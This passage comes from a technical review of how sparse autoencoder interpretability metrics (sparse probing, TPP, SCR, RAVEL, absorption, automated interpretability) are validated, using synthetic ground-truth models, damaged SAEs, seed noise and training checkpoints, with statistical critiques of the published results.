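All three pairs qualify. The first SAE is more polysemantic than the second, as predicted, and ties with the third. The second SAE has lower rate and distortion than the third but is less polysemantic, which violates the prediction. One of the three pairs is therefore a violation, so the true polysemanticity has $V = 1/3$ on these SAEs.

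The third SAE is a poor one that mixes the wrong concepts. Tang and colleagues showed that training can get stuck in such solutions. The trade-off doesn't imply that a worse SAE is purer.

The test works in some cases. In the toy model of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, an SAE trained with too low an L0 mixed concepts but had a lower error than an SAE with the correct directions. A faithful metric should rate the first SAE as more mixed, and $V$ would count a metric that didn't as wrong. Both SAEs had the same width and L0, and each was a good example of its kind. The closer a set of SAEs comes to those conditions, the stronger the evidence a violation gives against the metric.

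### Which pairs of SAEs qualify

SAEBench rarely meets those conditions. For each design, width and layer, Karvonen and colleagues trained one SAE for each of six L0 targets. According to *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a LessWrong forum post, lowering L0 makes reconstruction worse. If that holds at every step, no two of the six SAEs of one width form a qualifying pair, because the one with the lower rate always has the higher distortion. The correlation would then be uninformative too, because every SAE's two ranks add up to 7. The SAE that ranks first on rate ranks sixth on distortion, the next ranks second and fifth, and so on.

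This does not test whether latents get more mixed as L0 falls at a fixed width, which is the comparison that matters most to the theory.

Pairs of different widths qualify more easily. At the same L0, a wider SAE usually reconstructs better, so the test predicts that it will be more polysemantic, but it's not clear that it should be. Wider SAEs have more room for separate concepts and show less hedging, though they also show more absorption. Automated interpretability scores rise with width, which by itself would push $V$ above 0.5, regardless of any change in polysemanticity.

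Mencattini and colleagues don't state how many SAEs they used or which widths and layers they included, but their violation rates allow an estimate of the number of qualifying pairs. Each rate is a whole number of violations divided by the number of qualifying pairs. On TopK, the rates for isolation and TPP are 0.520 and 0.525, which differ by less than 0.006 even allowing for rounding. If both metrics used the same pairs, one violation changes the rate by less than 0.006, so there were at least 167 pairs. The smallest number of pairs that reproduces all nine TopK rates to three decimals is 202. For ReLU, it is 406.

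Six SAEs of one width form only 15 pairs, and all 18 SAEs across three widths form 153, including pairs that don't qualify. So the test almost certainly included more than the final SAEs from one layer. One likely source of the extra pairs is training checkpoints. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated SAEs with 16k latents at six points from the start of training to 500 million tokens, for both TopK and ReLU, the two designs in the test. Another possibility is that Mencattini and colleagues pooled several layers. That would cause a different problem, because squared error depends on the size of the activations, which varies between layers.

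Including training checkpoints would make the test seriously misleading. A TopK SAE keeps the same L0 throughout training while its distortion falls, so each later checkpoint forms a qualifying pair with every earlier one, and under the test, the later one should be more polysemantic. But an untrained SAE has random decoder directions, and in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost any concept, so its $P$ is close to 1. Training should lower $P$, so a perfect measure would fail the test on most of these pairs, and a high $V$ on them would be a good sign.

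*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, which appeared in the same month, includes a nearly opposite criterion, that a good metric should improve during training. A metric that improved at every checkpoint of a TopK SAE would meet this criterion and have $V = 1$ on the same checkpoints. The criterion seems much more reasonable early in training, when an SAE can still improve a lot on every measure. Late in training, an SAE could start to reduce its error by mixing concepts, and then the prediction of Mencattini and colleagues might be the better guide.

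Neither width nor training has been shown to explain the whole table. Absorption gets worse with width in most designs, so if only width mattered, absorption's $V$ would be well below 0.5. It is 0.480 on TopK and 0.766 on ReLU. Checkpoints could explain some of the difference, but checking this would require a list of the SAEs in the test.

The gap between the two designs is a reason for doubt. Sparse probing has a $V$ of 0.351 on TopK and 0.709 on ReLU, and TPP goes from 0.525 to 0.862. A metric could track polysemanticity in one design and not in another, but it would be surprising if nearly all of them got worse together. ReLU SAEs have the worst reconstruction of the seven designs in SAEBench, so they are probably further from the best achievable trade-off, which leaves room for one SAE to be better than another on everything. The ReLU results are consistent with this, since SAEs with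 a lower rate and distortion also tended to score better on eight of the nine metrics.

### What the results still support

Mencattini and colleagues describe their test as necessary but not sufficient, meaning that a metric that fails can't be tracking polysemanticity, while one that passes still might not be. They are right that passing is not sufficient. Sparse probing has the best $V$ on TopK, but its score also falls when a wider SAE divides a clean concept among several latents, so it could pass for that reason without detecting any mixing. The claim that passing is necessary is too strong, since the true $P$ can fail the test.

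The near-random results for isolation, TPP and absorption are therefore weak evidence about whether these metrics track polysemanticity. Mencattini and colleagues also don't state how many latents they ablated for TPP and SCR, a choice that can reverse a ranking.

Automated interpretability has the highest $V$ on both designs, and its correlations are the most negative. SAEs that compress activations better also get better automated interpretability scores, which is useful to know when comparing SAEs of different widths. Mencattini and colleagues suggest that the metric may be an unreliable measure of polysemanticity. The way the metric is computed supports that view better than $V$ does, because it can miss a weak second meaning and can give a perfect score to a mixture that is easy to describe.

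There seems to be no published reply to the test. In the closest later work, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) evaluated more than 600 SAEs, including those from SAEBench. They argue that a plain average over latents hides mixing where it matters most. In the median SAE, the ten latents that fire most often supply 7.8% of the total activation on an input, but in an SAE with 16,000 latents, those ten would make up only 0.06% of a plain average.

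Their alternative, DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation), groups latents by their average share of the total activation. Like automated interpretability, it starts from a written description of each sampled latent, but the scoring differs. A language model gets three texts, one each from the latent's low, middle and high activation ranges, and must order them using only the description. The score is the share of questions it orders exactly right, so guessing gives about 17%. The quarter of latents with the largest shares scored 61.8% on average, and the rest scored 64.1%.

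The difference is small, and it wasn't statistically significant for Gated or JumpReLU SAEs. But Zhang and Wang found that a lower L0 usually went with more activation concentrated in the dominant latents. In SAEs for GPT-2 small, this held in 17 of 18 combinations of width and design. Both findings fit the idea that a tighter limit on rate makes explanations less clean, even if the average latent doesn't become harder to describe. They don't validate $V$, because $P$ is a plain average over latents, and Zhang and Wang did not run the trade-off test on DAME.

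A fairer test would compare fully trained SAEs with the same design, width and L0, some trained with an added penalty on mixing. It would also need a baseline: the $V$ that the true $P$ gets on the same kind of SAEs. Mencattini and colleagues could have computed one from their synthetic sweep of 20 concepts, where they knew $P$ for every SAE, but they report $V$ only for the SAEBench metrics. Without that baseline, nobody knows whether a faithful metric should score near 0, near 0.5 or higher.

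## Testing the metrics where the true features are known

With synthetic data, researchers choose the concepts themselves, so they can measure how well an SAE has recovered them and check whether a metric's scores match that measurement. Most of the toy models described so far had 50 concepts or fewer, which is too few for a realistic test of a metric.

### SynthSAEBench-16k

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a much larger synthetic model. Their standard version, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 concept directions in 768 dimensions, with several complications that real activations probably share:

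- The directions overlap. On average, a direction has an absolute cosine of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour.
- There is a hierarchy. 10,880 of the concepts belong to 128 trees, in which a concept can be present only if its parent is, and two children of the same parent never occur together.
- Weak random correlations link concepts outside the hierarchy.
- Firing rates are uneven. The most common concept is present on about 40% of inputs and the rarest on about one in 2,000.

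An average input contains about 34 concepts at varying strengths. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents, fewer than the total number of concepts, because SAEs for language models presumably also have fewer latents than the model has concepts. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single high-end graphics card.

Two scores measure how well an SAE has done. The first is the ground-truth match, or GT-MCC (MCC stands for mean correlation coefficient). It pairs each latent with a different true concept, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and averages the similarities:

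$$\text{GT-MCC} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left| \cos(d_i, v_{\pi(i)}) \right| ,$$

where $\pi(i)$ is the concept paired with latent $i$. Random decoder directions would score roughly 0.15, because each would have about that cosine with its closest concept.

The second score, GT-F1, measures whether latents fire on the right inputs. It matches each latent to its most similar concept and computes the latent's F1 as a detector of that concept. If a latent fires on 100 inputs, 80 of which contain its concept, and 160 inputs contain the concept overall, then precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.62. Absorption can lower a general latent's recall and F1 while leaving its decoder direction perfect and its GT-MCC high.

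GT-MCC does not measure polysemanticity, since it can be higher for an SAE with a mixed latent than for one with pure duplicates. Suppose there are two orthogonal concepts and two latents. If both latents point along the first concept, $P$ is 0, but GT-MCC is only 0.5, because the second latent has to be paired with a concept it doesn't resemble. If one latent points along the first concept and the other points halfway between the two, $P$ rises to 0.25 and GT-MCC rises to 0.85.

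The two are still related. A latent's cosine with its closest concept is at least as large as its cosine with the concept it was paired with, and the average of squares is at least the square of the average. With no more latents than concepts, it follows that

$$P \le 1 - \text{GT-MCC}^2 .$$

A high GT-MCC guarantees low polysemanticity, but a low GT-MCC may come from either mixing or duplication. A metric that correlates with GT-MCC is a reasonable candidate for tracking $P$, though the correlation alone doesn't show that it tracks $P$.

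### How well SAEs recover known concepts

Matryoshka SAEs had the best GT-MCC and GT-F1 of the five designs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained, despite poor reconstruction. Their GT-F1 peaked at about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for supervised probes on the 4,096 most common concepts. This comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the researchers tuned each probe's threshold to maximise F1, while a latent counts as firing whenever its value is above zero.

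Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor GT-MCC and GT-F1. They select latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits the part of the activation not yet reconstructed. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same concepts into fewer dimensions, the concepts' directions overlapped more. The other SAE designs then explained less of the variance, while matching pursuit SAEs explained more, even though their GT-MCC and GT-F1 fell. They were apparently using the accidental overlaps between directions to fit the data.

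Korznikov and colleagues also found a large gap between reconstruction and recovery in the model with 3,200 concepts described earlier. When firing rates were uneven, four designs each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

They also trained their four designs on SynthSAEBench-16k, where Matryoshka had the lowest average similarity to the true directions and TopK the highest. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best. The two groups used different training settings and slightly different recovery scores, and it isn't clear which difference caused the reversal. So even when the true concepts are known, a ranking of SAE designs can depend on the training settings or the exact score used.

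### Three SAEBench metrics against known concepts

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin used this model to test sparse probing, TPP and SCR. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, covering five designs (ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit) at seven L0 values from 15 to 45. A working metric should rank these SAEs in roughly the same order as GT-MCC or GT-F1.

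He then built a synthetic version of each metric:

- Sparse probing had 92 yes-or-no tasks. Some asked whether a single concept was present. Others asked about a combination such as "A or B", because a human idea like "the letter L" may correspond to separate concepts for the capital and lowercase letters.
- TPP used 60 groups of four sibling concepts in place of professions.
- SCR used 9 to 12 pairs of concepts from different trees, one as the wanted concept and the other as the unwanted cue.

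Chanin assumed that an SAE with 4,096 latents would learn roughly the 4,096 most common concepts. The other 12,288 concepts served as a control, since a metric that rates an SAE by concepts it doesn't represent is measuring something other than the SAE's quality. The table gives the Spearman correlations with GT-MCC. The three columns are for $k$ = 1, 4 and 16 in sparse probing and for $N$ = 10, 100 and 500 in TPP and SCR.

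| Test | Smallest *k* or *N* | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single common concepts | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of common concepts | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| Sparse probing, common and rare concepts combined | +0.55 | +0.65 | +0.82 |
| Sparse probing, single rare concepts (control) | +0.01 | +0.23 | +0.19 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of rare concepts (control) | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |
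| TPP, common concepts | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP, rare concepts (control) | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
| SCR, common concepts | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

With 35 SAEs, an unrelated metric would get a correlation between about −0.34 and +0.34 in 95% of cases.

Sparse probing did best. Its correlation was positive for every task involving common concepts and mostly within the range of chance for the controls. The correlation dropped to +0.49 for single concepts at $k = 16$ because nearly every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on those tasks, so the metric could barely distinguish between SAEs even though their GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

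Sparse probing tracked GT-MCC better than GT-F1, even though sparse probing uses only the latents' firing and GT-MCC uses only their decoder directions. Chanin attributes this to the probe's ability to set its own threshold, so that firing weakly on too many inputs lowers a latent's probing score only a little. A higher L0 causes more of this excess firing, which lowers GT-F1 in most designs but leaves GT-MCC level or slightly higher. Some of the correlation between sparse probing and GT-MCC could therefore come from L0 alone, since any metric that rose with L0 would partly agree with GT-MCC on these 35 SAEs.

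TPP had no relation to GT-MCC at $N = 10$, and its correlation with GT-F1 was −0.69, so SAEs whose latents fired more accurately tended to get lower TPP scores. TPP's correlation with GT-MCC was higher for rare concepts than for common ones at every $N$ in the table. Chanin suggests TPP may be responding to mixing between the concepts the SAE holds and those it doesn't.

The choice of concepts may also have contributed. All the TPP groups came from the bottom level of the trees, which begins after the 2,688 most common concepts. The "common" groups therefore came from the rarest third of the concepts that the SAEs were supposed to have learned, and each of these concepts appeared in fewer than 1% of inputs. Some SAEs may not have learned them well, which would make the test less distinct from its control. TPP might do better with common professions in real text.

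The correlation between SCR and GT-MCC changed sign, from +0.65 at $N = 10$ to −0.64 at $N = 500$, where better SAEs tended to score lower. However, 500 latents are 12% of these SAEs but only 0.8% of an SAE with 65,000 latents. If the share matters more than the number, SCR at $N = 500$ would be less affected on a wide SAE for Gemma. SAEBench mainly reports $N = 20$, where the correlation on synthetic data was still positive.

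A more serious problem is that a perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR at $N = 10$. Chanin constructed this SAE with the 4,096 most common directions as its decoder and an encoder that returned each concept's exact strength, so its GT-MCC and GT-F1 are both 1 and its polysemanticity is 0. Its low SCR rank may be due to the concept hierarchy. A biased probe can partly detect the unwanted concept from its parent or children, and the perfect SAE gives each of those its own latent. A trained SAE may merge several of them into one latent, so ablating ten latents could remove more of the information the probe uses. If so, SCR would give some SAEs higher scores because they mix concepts, which it is meant to penalise.

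SCR's validity also depends on the batch size used to train the probe. On a slightly larger set of 39 SAEs that included the perfect one and three damaged ones, SCR's correlation with GT-MCC at $N = 10$ was +0.79 with SAEBench's batch size of 16 and +0.54 with a batch size of 64.

### Other synthetic models, and metrics left out

Chanin repeated the tests on three variants of the synthetic model, training five new SAEs on each. At $N = 10$, SCR's correlation with GT-MCC was +0.90 when concept strengths varied more, +0.30 when concepts fired half as often, and −0.10 when they fired 1.5 times as often.

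He argues that noise from the choice of tasks can't explain a swing this large. But the choice of SAEs also adds noise, and with only five SAEs, a true correlation of 0.65 could plausibly produce measured correlations of both +0.90 and −0.10. The variants show that SCR's good result at $N = 10$ may not hold elsewhere, but they don't establish that firing rates caused the change.

Firing rates did seem to affect the control for sparse probing. With the damaged and perfect SAEs included, its correlation with GT-MCC on single rare concepts at $k = 16$ was +0.13 when concepts fired half as often and +0.73 when they fired 1.5 times as often. When a rare concept fires more often, a probe can detect it through latents for related common concepts. Nobody knows how often concepts fire in a language model, so the clear separation between common and rare concepts in the main test may not hold there.

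The audit did not test the isolation score, automated interpretability or absorption on known concepts. Synthetic vectors can't be used for RAVEL, which needs a language model that answers questions, or for automated interpretability, which needs text that a person could describe. Absorption looks testable in principle, because SynthSAEBench-16k has known parents and children and the projection-based absorption metric needs only a probe and activations.

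### Damaged SAEs on Gemma

Deliberately damaging an SAE gives a partial check on the remaining metrics. The next table adds scores on the other metrics to the TPP and SCR results already given for Chanin's shuffled and random SAEs. He made these SAEs from a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents. Each score is an average over three runs on a reduced set of tasks.

| Metric | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
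|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, *k* = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, sae-probes version | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| TPP, *N* = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR, *N* = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling had no effect on sparse probing or automated interpretability, because both use only the latents' activations, which come from the encoder. These metrics can show that a latent fires on French text, but not that its decoder direction represents French. A researcher who relied on them to choose a latent for steering could add a direction unrelated to French.

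This experiment doesn't show that the two metrics miss polysemanticity as $P$ defines it, because shuffling keeps the same set of decoder directions and so leaves $P$ and GT-MCC unchanged. However, the two metrics would miss a change that turned every decoder direction into a mixture, since no change to the decoder affects them. Sparse probing can still track GT-MCC across trained SAEs because training adjusts the encoder and decoder together, so an SAE with good decoder directions usually has a good encoder too.

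The other three metrics, TPP, SCR and RAVEL, all scored lower. TPP fell from 0.046 to 0.004, but with three runs and a standard deviation of 0.029 in the original score, this could be noise. SCR's fall is much clearer. RAVEL's score of 0.290 is well below the 0.5 that an edit gets for changing nothing, probably because the ruined reconstruction had already lost many of the facts. The score is therefore weak evidence of whether RAVEL detects mixed latents.

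The random SAE also provides baseline scores for the metrics. Its sparse probing accuracy is 0.744, above the 0.5 expected by chance, because some of its 16,384 random latents will correlate with almost any concept. Beating chance on this metric therefore doesn't show that an SAE's features are meaningful. On automated interpretability, the random SAE scores 0.694, close to the 0.71 a model would get on SAEBench's usual test by always answering "no".

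### SAEs with one random half

The partly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested on RAVEL are also relevant to the other metrics. The next table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, *k* = 1 | Sparse probing, *k* = 5 | RAVEL disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
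| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

They conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs and that current metrics can't certify that features are meaningful. The second conclusion seems right, but "match" is too strong. Their summary gives baseline scores of 0.69 on sparse probing and 0.73 on RAVEL, against 0.72 on both for the trained SAE, but the two baseline scores come from different SAEs. No single baseline is close to the trained SAE in every column.

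Sparse probing uses only the encoder, which was free to learn in the frozen-decoder baseline, so that baseline's good result is also to be expected. The frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline here, and at $k = 5$ it scores well below the trained SAE (0.731 against 0.849). The most troubling result is still that the trained SAE and the SAE with a nearly random decoder score almost the same on RAVEL, because RAVEL does use the decoder.

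Raising that decoder's minimum cosine similarity with its starting directions from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered explained variance from 0.785 to 0.691, but lowered the RAVEL score only from 0.728 to 0.681. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary training works in a similar way. In one JumpReLU SAE, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, when most decoder directions were still close to where they had started, and eventually rose to 0.86.

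The automated interpretability test covered 200 latents and was balanced, so guessing would score 0.5. A BatchTopK SAE whose decoder was kept close to its initial values scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. With a frozen random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, so scores on this metric do fall when the encoder is random.

The results at layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B are weaker evidence than they seem. In these settings, fully trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 on RAVEL, and most baselines scored between 0.48 and 0.52. Changing nothing scores about 0.5, so the SAEs and baselines scored about the same mainly because none of them supported useful edits. Across all the settings, trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing at $k = 1$ and 20 of 30 on RAVEL.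 The remaining comparisons don't show that the scores were equal, because there were only three runs per SAE.

Korznikov and colleagues address the objection that an SAE might represent concepts through groups of latents even if single latents mean little. They reply that researchers label and steer latents one at a time, and that trained SAEs beat the best baseline by only 3% to 8% even when a probe can use five latents. The first reply is convincing, but the second depends on sparse probing, which doesn't use the decoder and on which even weak baselines score well.

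### SAEs trained on random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model and trained the SAEs normally. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance as the original weights. In another, they replaced all the weights except the token embeddings, and in a third they used the model as it was before training. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so a token had no consistent representation.

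A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the latent fires on highlighted tokens in new examples. Scores for the randomised models were similar to those for the trained one in many settings, especially for the larger models, and explained variance was also fairly similar. The noise control scored near chance. So a good automated interpretability score is not evidence that a latent represents something the model learned.

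Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, and in the randomised models latents tended to fire on one or a few. A latent that fires only on the word "bank" is easy to describe and in one sense monosemantic, so the randomised models' interpretability scores are not evidence that the metric misses polysemanticity. In the trained model, the activity spread over more tokens in later layers, as expected if latents there represent more abstract concepts. The interpretability score did not reflect that difference.

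Heap and colleagues also consider a defence of SAEs. A random network still transforms its input, and language is already sparse, since most words and topics are absent from any given sentence. In small experiments, random networks preserved that sparsity and sometimes increased it, so the SAEs may have accurately described the little that the random models did.

In earlier comparisons, the metrics distinguished trained models from random ones more clearly. Bricken and colleagues found that automated interpretability separated trained and random one-layer models, and Heap and colleagues likewise found a wider gap between trained and random models in their smallest models. SAEs also recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs because useful concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the input,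 so the input gives a random network less structure to pass on.

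## Noise, behaviour during training and agreement between metrics

A metric that tracks the true features on average can still be too noisy to show which of two SAEs is better. David Chanin tested for this on language models in the remaining parts of *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

### Reseed noise

Several steps in SAEBench are random, such as training the probes and choosing which latents to describe. Chanin evaluated one Gemma Scope SAE (65k latents, layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B) five times with different random seeds. The SAE was the same each time, so any spread in its scores is noise from the metric. The relative spread below is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

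| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Relative spread | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, *k* = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, *k* = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| RAVEL isolation | 0.736 | 0.018 | 2.5% | 0.071 |
| SCR, *N* = 20 | 0.263 | 0.008 | 3.2% | 0.031 |
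| TPP, *N* = 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 39% | 0.039 |
| TPP, *N* = 20 | 0.045 | 0.016 | 36% | 0.063 |
| TPP, *N* = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

The last column is the smallest gap between two SAEs, each evaluated once, that would be significant at the 95% level. With $s$ for the standard deviation, it is

$$|\Delta|^{*} = t \cdot s\sqrt{2} .$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy. The factor $t$ is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$. For the isolation score, this gives 2.78 × 1.41 × 0.018 = 0.071. If one SAE scores 0.74 on isolation and another scores 0.70, the gap could easily be noise. Averaging five runs of each SAE would lower the threshold to about 0.026. (Chanin gives multipliers of 1.6 and 1.0 times $s$ for three and five runs, but his formula gives 2.3 and 1.5.)

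The threshold for TPP is larger than the score itself at both $N = 10$ and SAEBench's main setting of $N = 20$. The relative spread is smaller at $N = 500$ than at $N = 10$ only because the score is 14 times as high. The standard deviation is 0.010 at both settings, so the relative spread exaggerates how much TPP improves at large $N$.

Disentanglement is much steadier than isolation, even though it is the average of isolation and cause, so the noise in those two scores must cancel. The published standard deviations imply a correlation of about −0.99 between cause and isolation across the five runs. Presumably the mask copies slightly more in some runs than in others, which raises one score and lowers the other. This cancellation doesn't help a researcher who specifically wants to know how well an edit preserves other facts.

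The noise also depends on the SAE. TPP at $N = 10$ had a relative spread of 14% on an SAE for GPT-2 small and 18% on one for Llama-3.1-8B. For SCR at $N = 500$, the GPT-2 SAE had the larger spread, 27% compared with 6% on the Gemma SAE. Karvonen and colleagues list reproducibility among their requirements for SAEBench. Fixing the seed makes a score repeatable but doesn't bring it closer to the average over seeds.

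### Scores during training

Chanin also trained four SAEs with 32,768 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each, and evaluated them at checkpoints during training. Two were BatchTopK and two were Matryoshka SAEs, with either 50 or 100 active latents. The table shows how fast TPP changed, in points per billion tokens, after the first 100 million tokens.

| SAE | *N* = 2 | *N* = 10 | *N* = 20 | *N* = 50 | *N* = 500 |
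|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, 50 active | +0.039 | +0.010 | −0.017 | −0.048 | −0.030 |
| BatchTopK, 100 active | +0.016 | +0.028 | +0.014 | −0.029 | −0.062 |
| Matryoshka, 50 active | +0.037 | +0.025 | +0.002 | −0.021 | −0.026 |
| Matryoshka, 100 active | +0.019 | +0.039 | +0.007 | −0.021 | −0.046 |

TPP rose for all four SAEs when $N$ was 10 or less. Both TPP and SCR fell for all four when $N$ was 50 or more, and SCR also fell for both BatchTopK SAEs at $N = 10$.

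This seems to contradict the 2024 validation, in which Karvonen and colleagues found that TPP rises during training. But the two experiments have little in common:

| | 2024 validation | Chanin's audit |
|---|---|---|
| Latents ablated | Up to 50 | 2 to 500 |
| Layer of Gemma-2-2B | 19 | 12 |
| Training length | 200 million tokens | 1.5 billion tokens |
| Period covered | From the start | After the first 100 million tokens |
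| Designs followed through training | ReLU and TopK | BatchTopK and Matryoshka |
| Language-model filter on latents | Yes | No |

The TopK SAEs of 2024 had reached 80% of their final TPP score after 20 million tokens, long before the period Chanin's table covers. Both results would be right if TPP at $N = 50$ rose quickly at first and then slowly declined. The layer and the filter could also matter, and these two experiments can't distinguish between the explanations.

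The decline at $N = 500$ shows only that a partly trained SAE can outscore a fully trained one. Chanin argues that it implies an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, but the slopes don't show that, because he left the untrained checkpoints out of the analysis.

A score can also fall because the SAE itself has got worse. On the SAEBench release page, Karvonen and colleagues note that absorption increases with training time, which may well be a real change in the SAEs. TPP poses a harder problem, because the same SAE's score improves during training at $N = 10$ and worsens at $N = 50$. Someone using TPP to decide when to stop training would get opposite answers from two reasonable settings.

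Chanin then compared the spread between the four SAEs' average scores with the random movement of each score from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio of spread to movement was 14 for mean squared error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 2.6 for disentanglement and 1.8 for automated interpretability. For isolation it was at most 1.0, so one checkpoint is weak evidence of which of these SAEs has the better isolation score. TPP separated the SAEs best at $N = 50$ and $N = 100$, where its ratios were between 3.0 and 3.9, but its scores are hardest to trust at those settings because they fall during training.

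### Similar SAEs and training seeds

Researchers usually compare SAEs that are more alike than these four. For a test closer to practice, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested subsets each training step used. He trained each variant three times with different seeds, for 300 million tokens. He then split the variance of each metric's scores into parts due to the variant, the training seed and the checkpoint. The last column below gives the average rank correlation between the rankings from different seeds.

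| Metric | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 | +1.00 |
| sae-probes, *k* = 1 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 | +0.67 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 | +0.20 |
| SCR, *N* = 20 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| RAVEL isolation | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | +0.67 |
| TPP, *N* = 10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 | −0.20 |
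| TPP, *N* = 500 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | +0.87 |
| Sparse probing, *k* = 1 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 | −0.33 |

Chanin treats a variant share above 0.20 as reliable evidence that a metric distinguishes between the variants. Seven of 34 scores exceeded this threshold: four reconstruction metrics, sae-probes at $k = 1$ and $k = 5$, and disentanglement. In his simulation, pure noise exceeded it in fewer than one in a thousand trials.

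That simulation treats all 108 scores for a metric as independent, although each training run produced nine of them. Even if the variants were equally good, their averages over three seeds would differ by chance, with a variance about a third of that between seeds. For SCR at $N = 20$, a third of the seed share of 0.68 is 0.23, which is more than the variant share of 0.15, so differences between seeds could explain all of it. For disentanglement, a third of the seed share of 0.26 is 0.09, and the variant share is 0.25. With so few runs, a gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in ten, so disentanglement's place among the seven is doubtful. The result for sae-probes is much more secure.

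A metric can also rank the variants consistently despite a low variant share. TPP at $N = 500$ ordered the variants almost identically for every seed, but its variant share is only 0.05 because the score changes so much between checkpoints. Part of that change is a steady decline over training.

For nine of the 34 scores (26%), including TPP and SCR at $N = 10$ and sparse probing at $k = 1$, each of the three seeds produced a different winner. Random rankings would give three different winners 38% of the time. For these nine scores, a researcher who had trained each variant only once would have reported a winner that depended on the seed.

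### Agreement between metrics

Chanin ranked the four SAEs in each group by each metric and correlated the rankings. He left out any metric whose scores varied more between checkpoints than between SAEs. The average correlation between metrics was +0.44 among the four very different SAEs. Among the four similar ones it was +0.08, and sparse probing at $k = 1$ correlated at −0.4 with sparse probing at $k = 10$.

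He concludes that SAEBench ranks SAEs reliably only when they are obviously different. That may be true, but four SAEs are too few to show it. Four SAEs can be ordered in only 24 ways, so two unrelated metrics would agree perfectly one time in 24. Nine of the 24 orders give a correlation of −0.4 or lower, so 37.5% of the time, two unrelated metrics would disagree at least as much as the two versions of sparse probing did.

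Averaging over many pairs of metrics helps less than the number of pairs suggests. The +0.44 average covers 435 pairs of 30 metrics, but every pair uses the same four SAEs. Many of the metrics are also versions of one metric at different settings, such as TPP at $N = 50$ and at $N = 100$, which share most of their procedure. The +0.08 average covers only 17 metrics, so the two averages describe different sets of metrics.

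### Where the SAEBench metrics part ways

SAEBench itself offers better evidence about disagreement, because Karvonen and colleagues evaluated over 200 SAEs and could see whether a pattern held across designs. The metrics differ in which L0 gives the best scores and in what happens as SAEs get wider:

| Metric | L0 with the best scores | Effect of more latents |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | High | Better |
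| Automated interpretability | Low | Better |
| Absorption | High | Worse for most designs, only slightly for Matryoshka |
| SCR | Mostly 20 to 200 | Worse for most designs, usually better for Matryoshka |
| TPP | Above 400 | Worse in Gemma Scope SAEs |

RAVEL and TPP scores are highest at an L0 above 400. A low L0 may force several concepts into each active latent, but that probably isn't the only reason, since SCR also rewards separate latents for separate concepts and its scores don't improve at high L0. On the release page, Karvonen and colleagues call the difference between SCR and TPP confusing. They recommend an L0 between 50 and 150 as a compromise, although no single value suits every metric.

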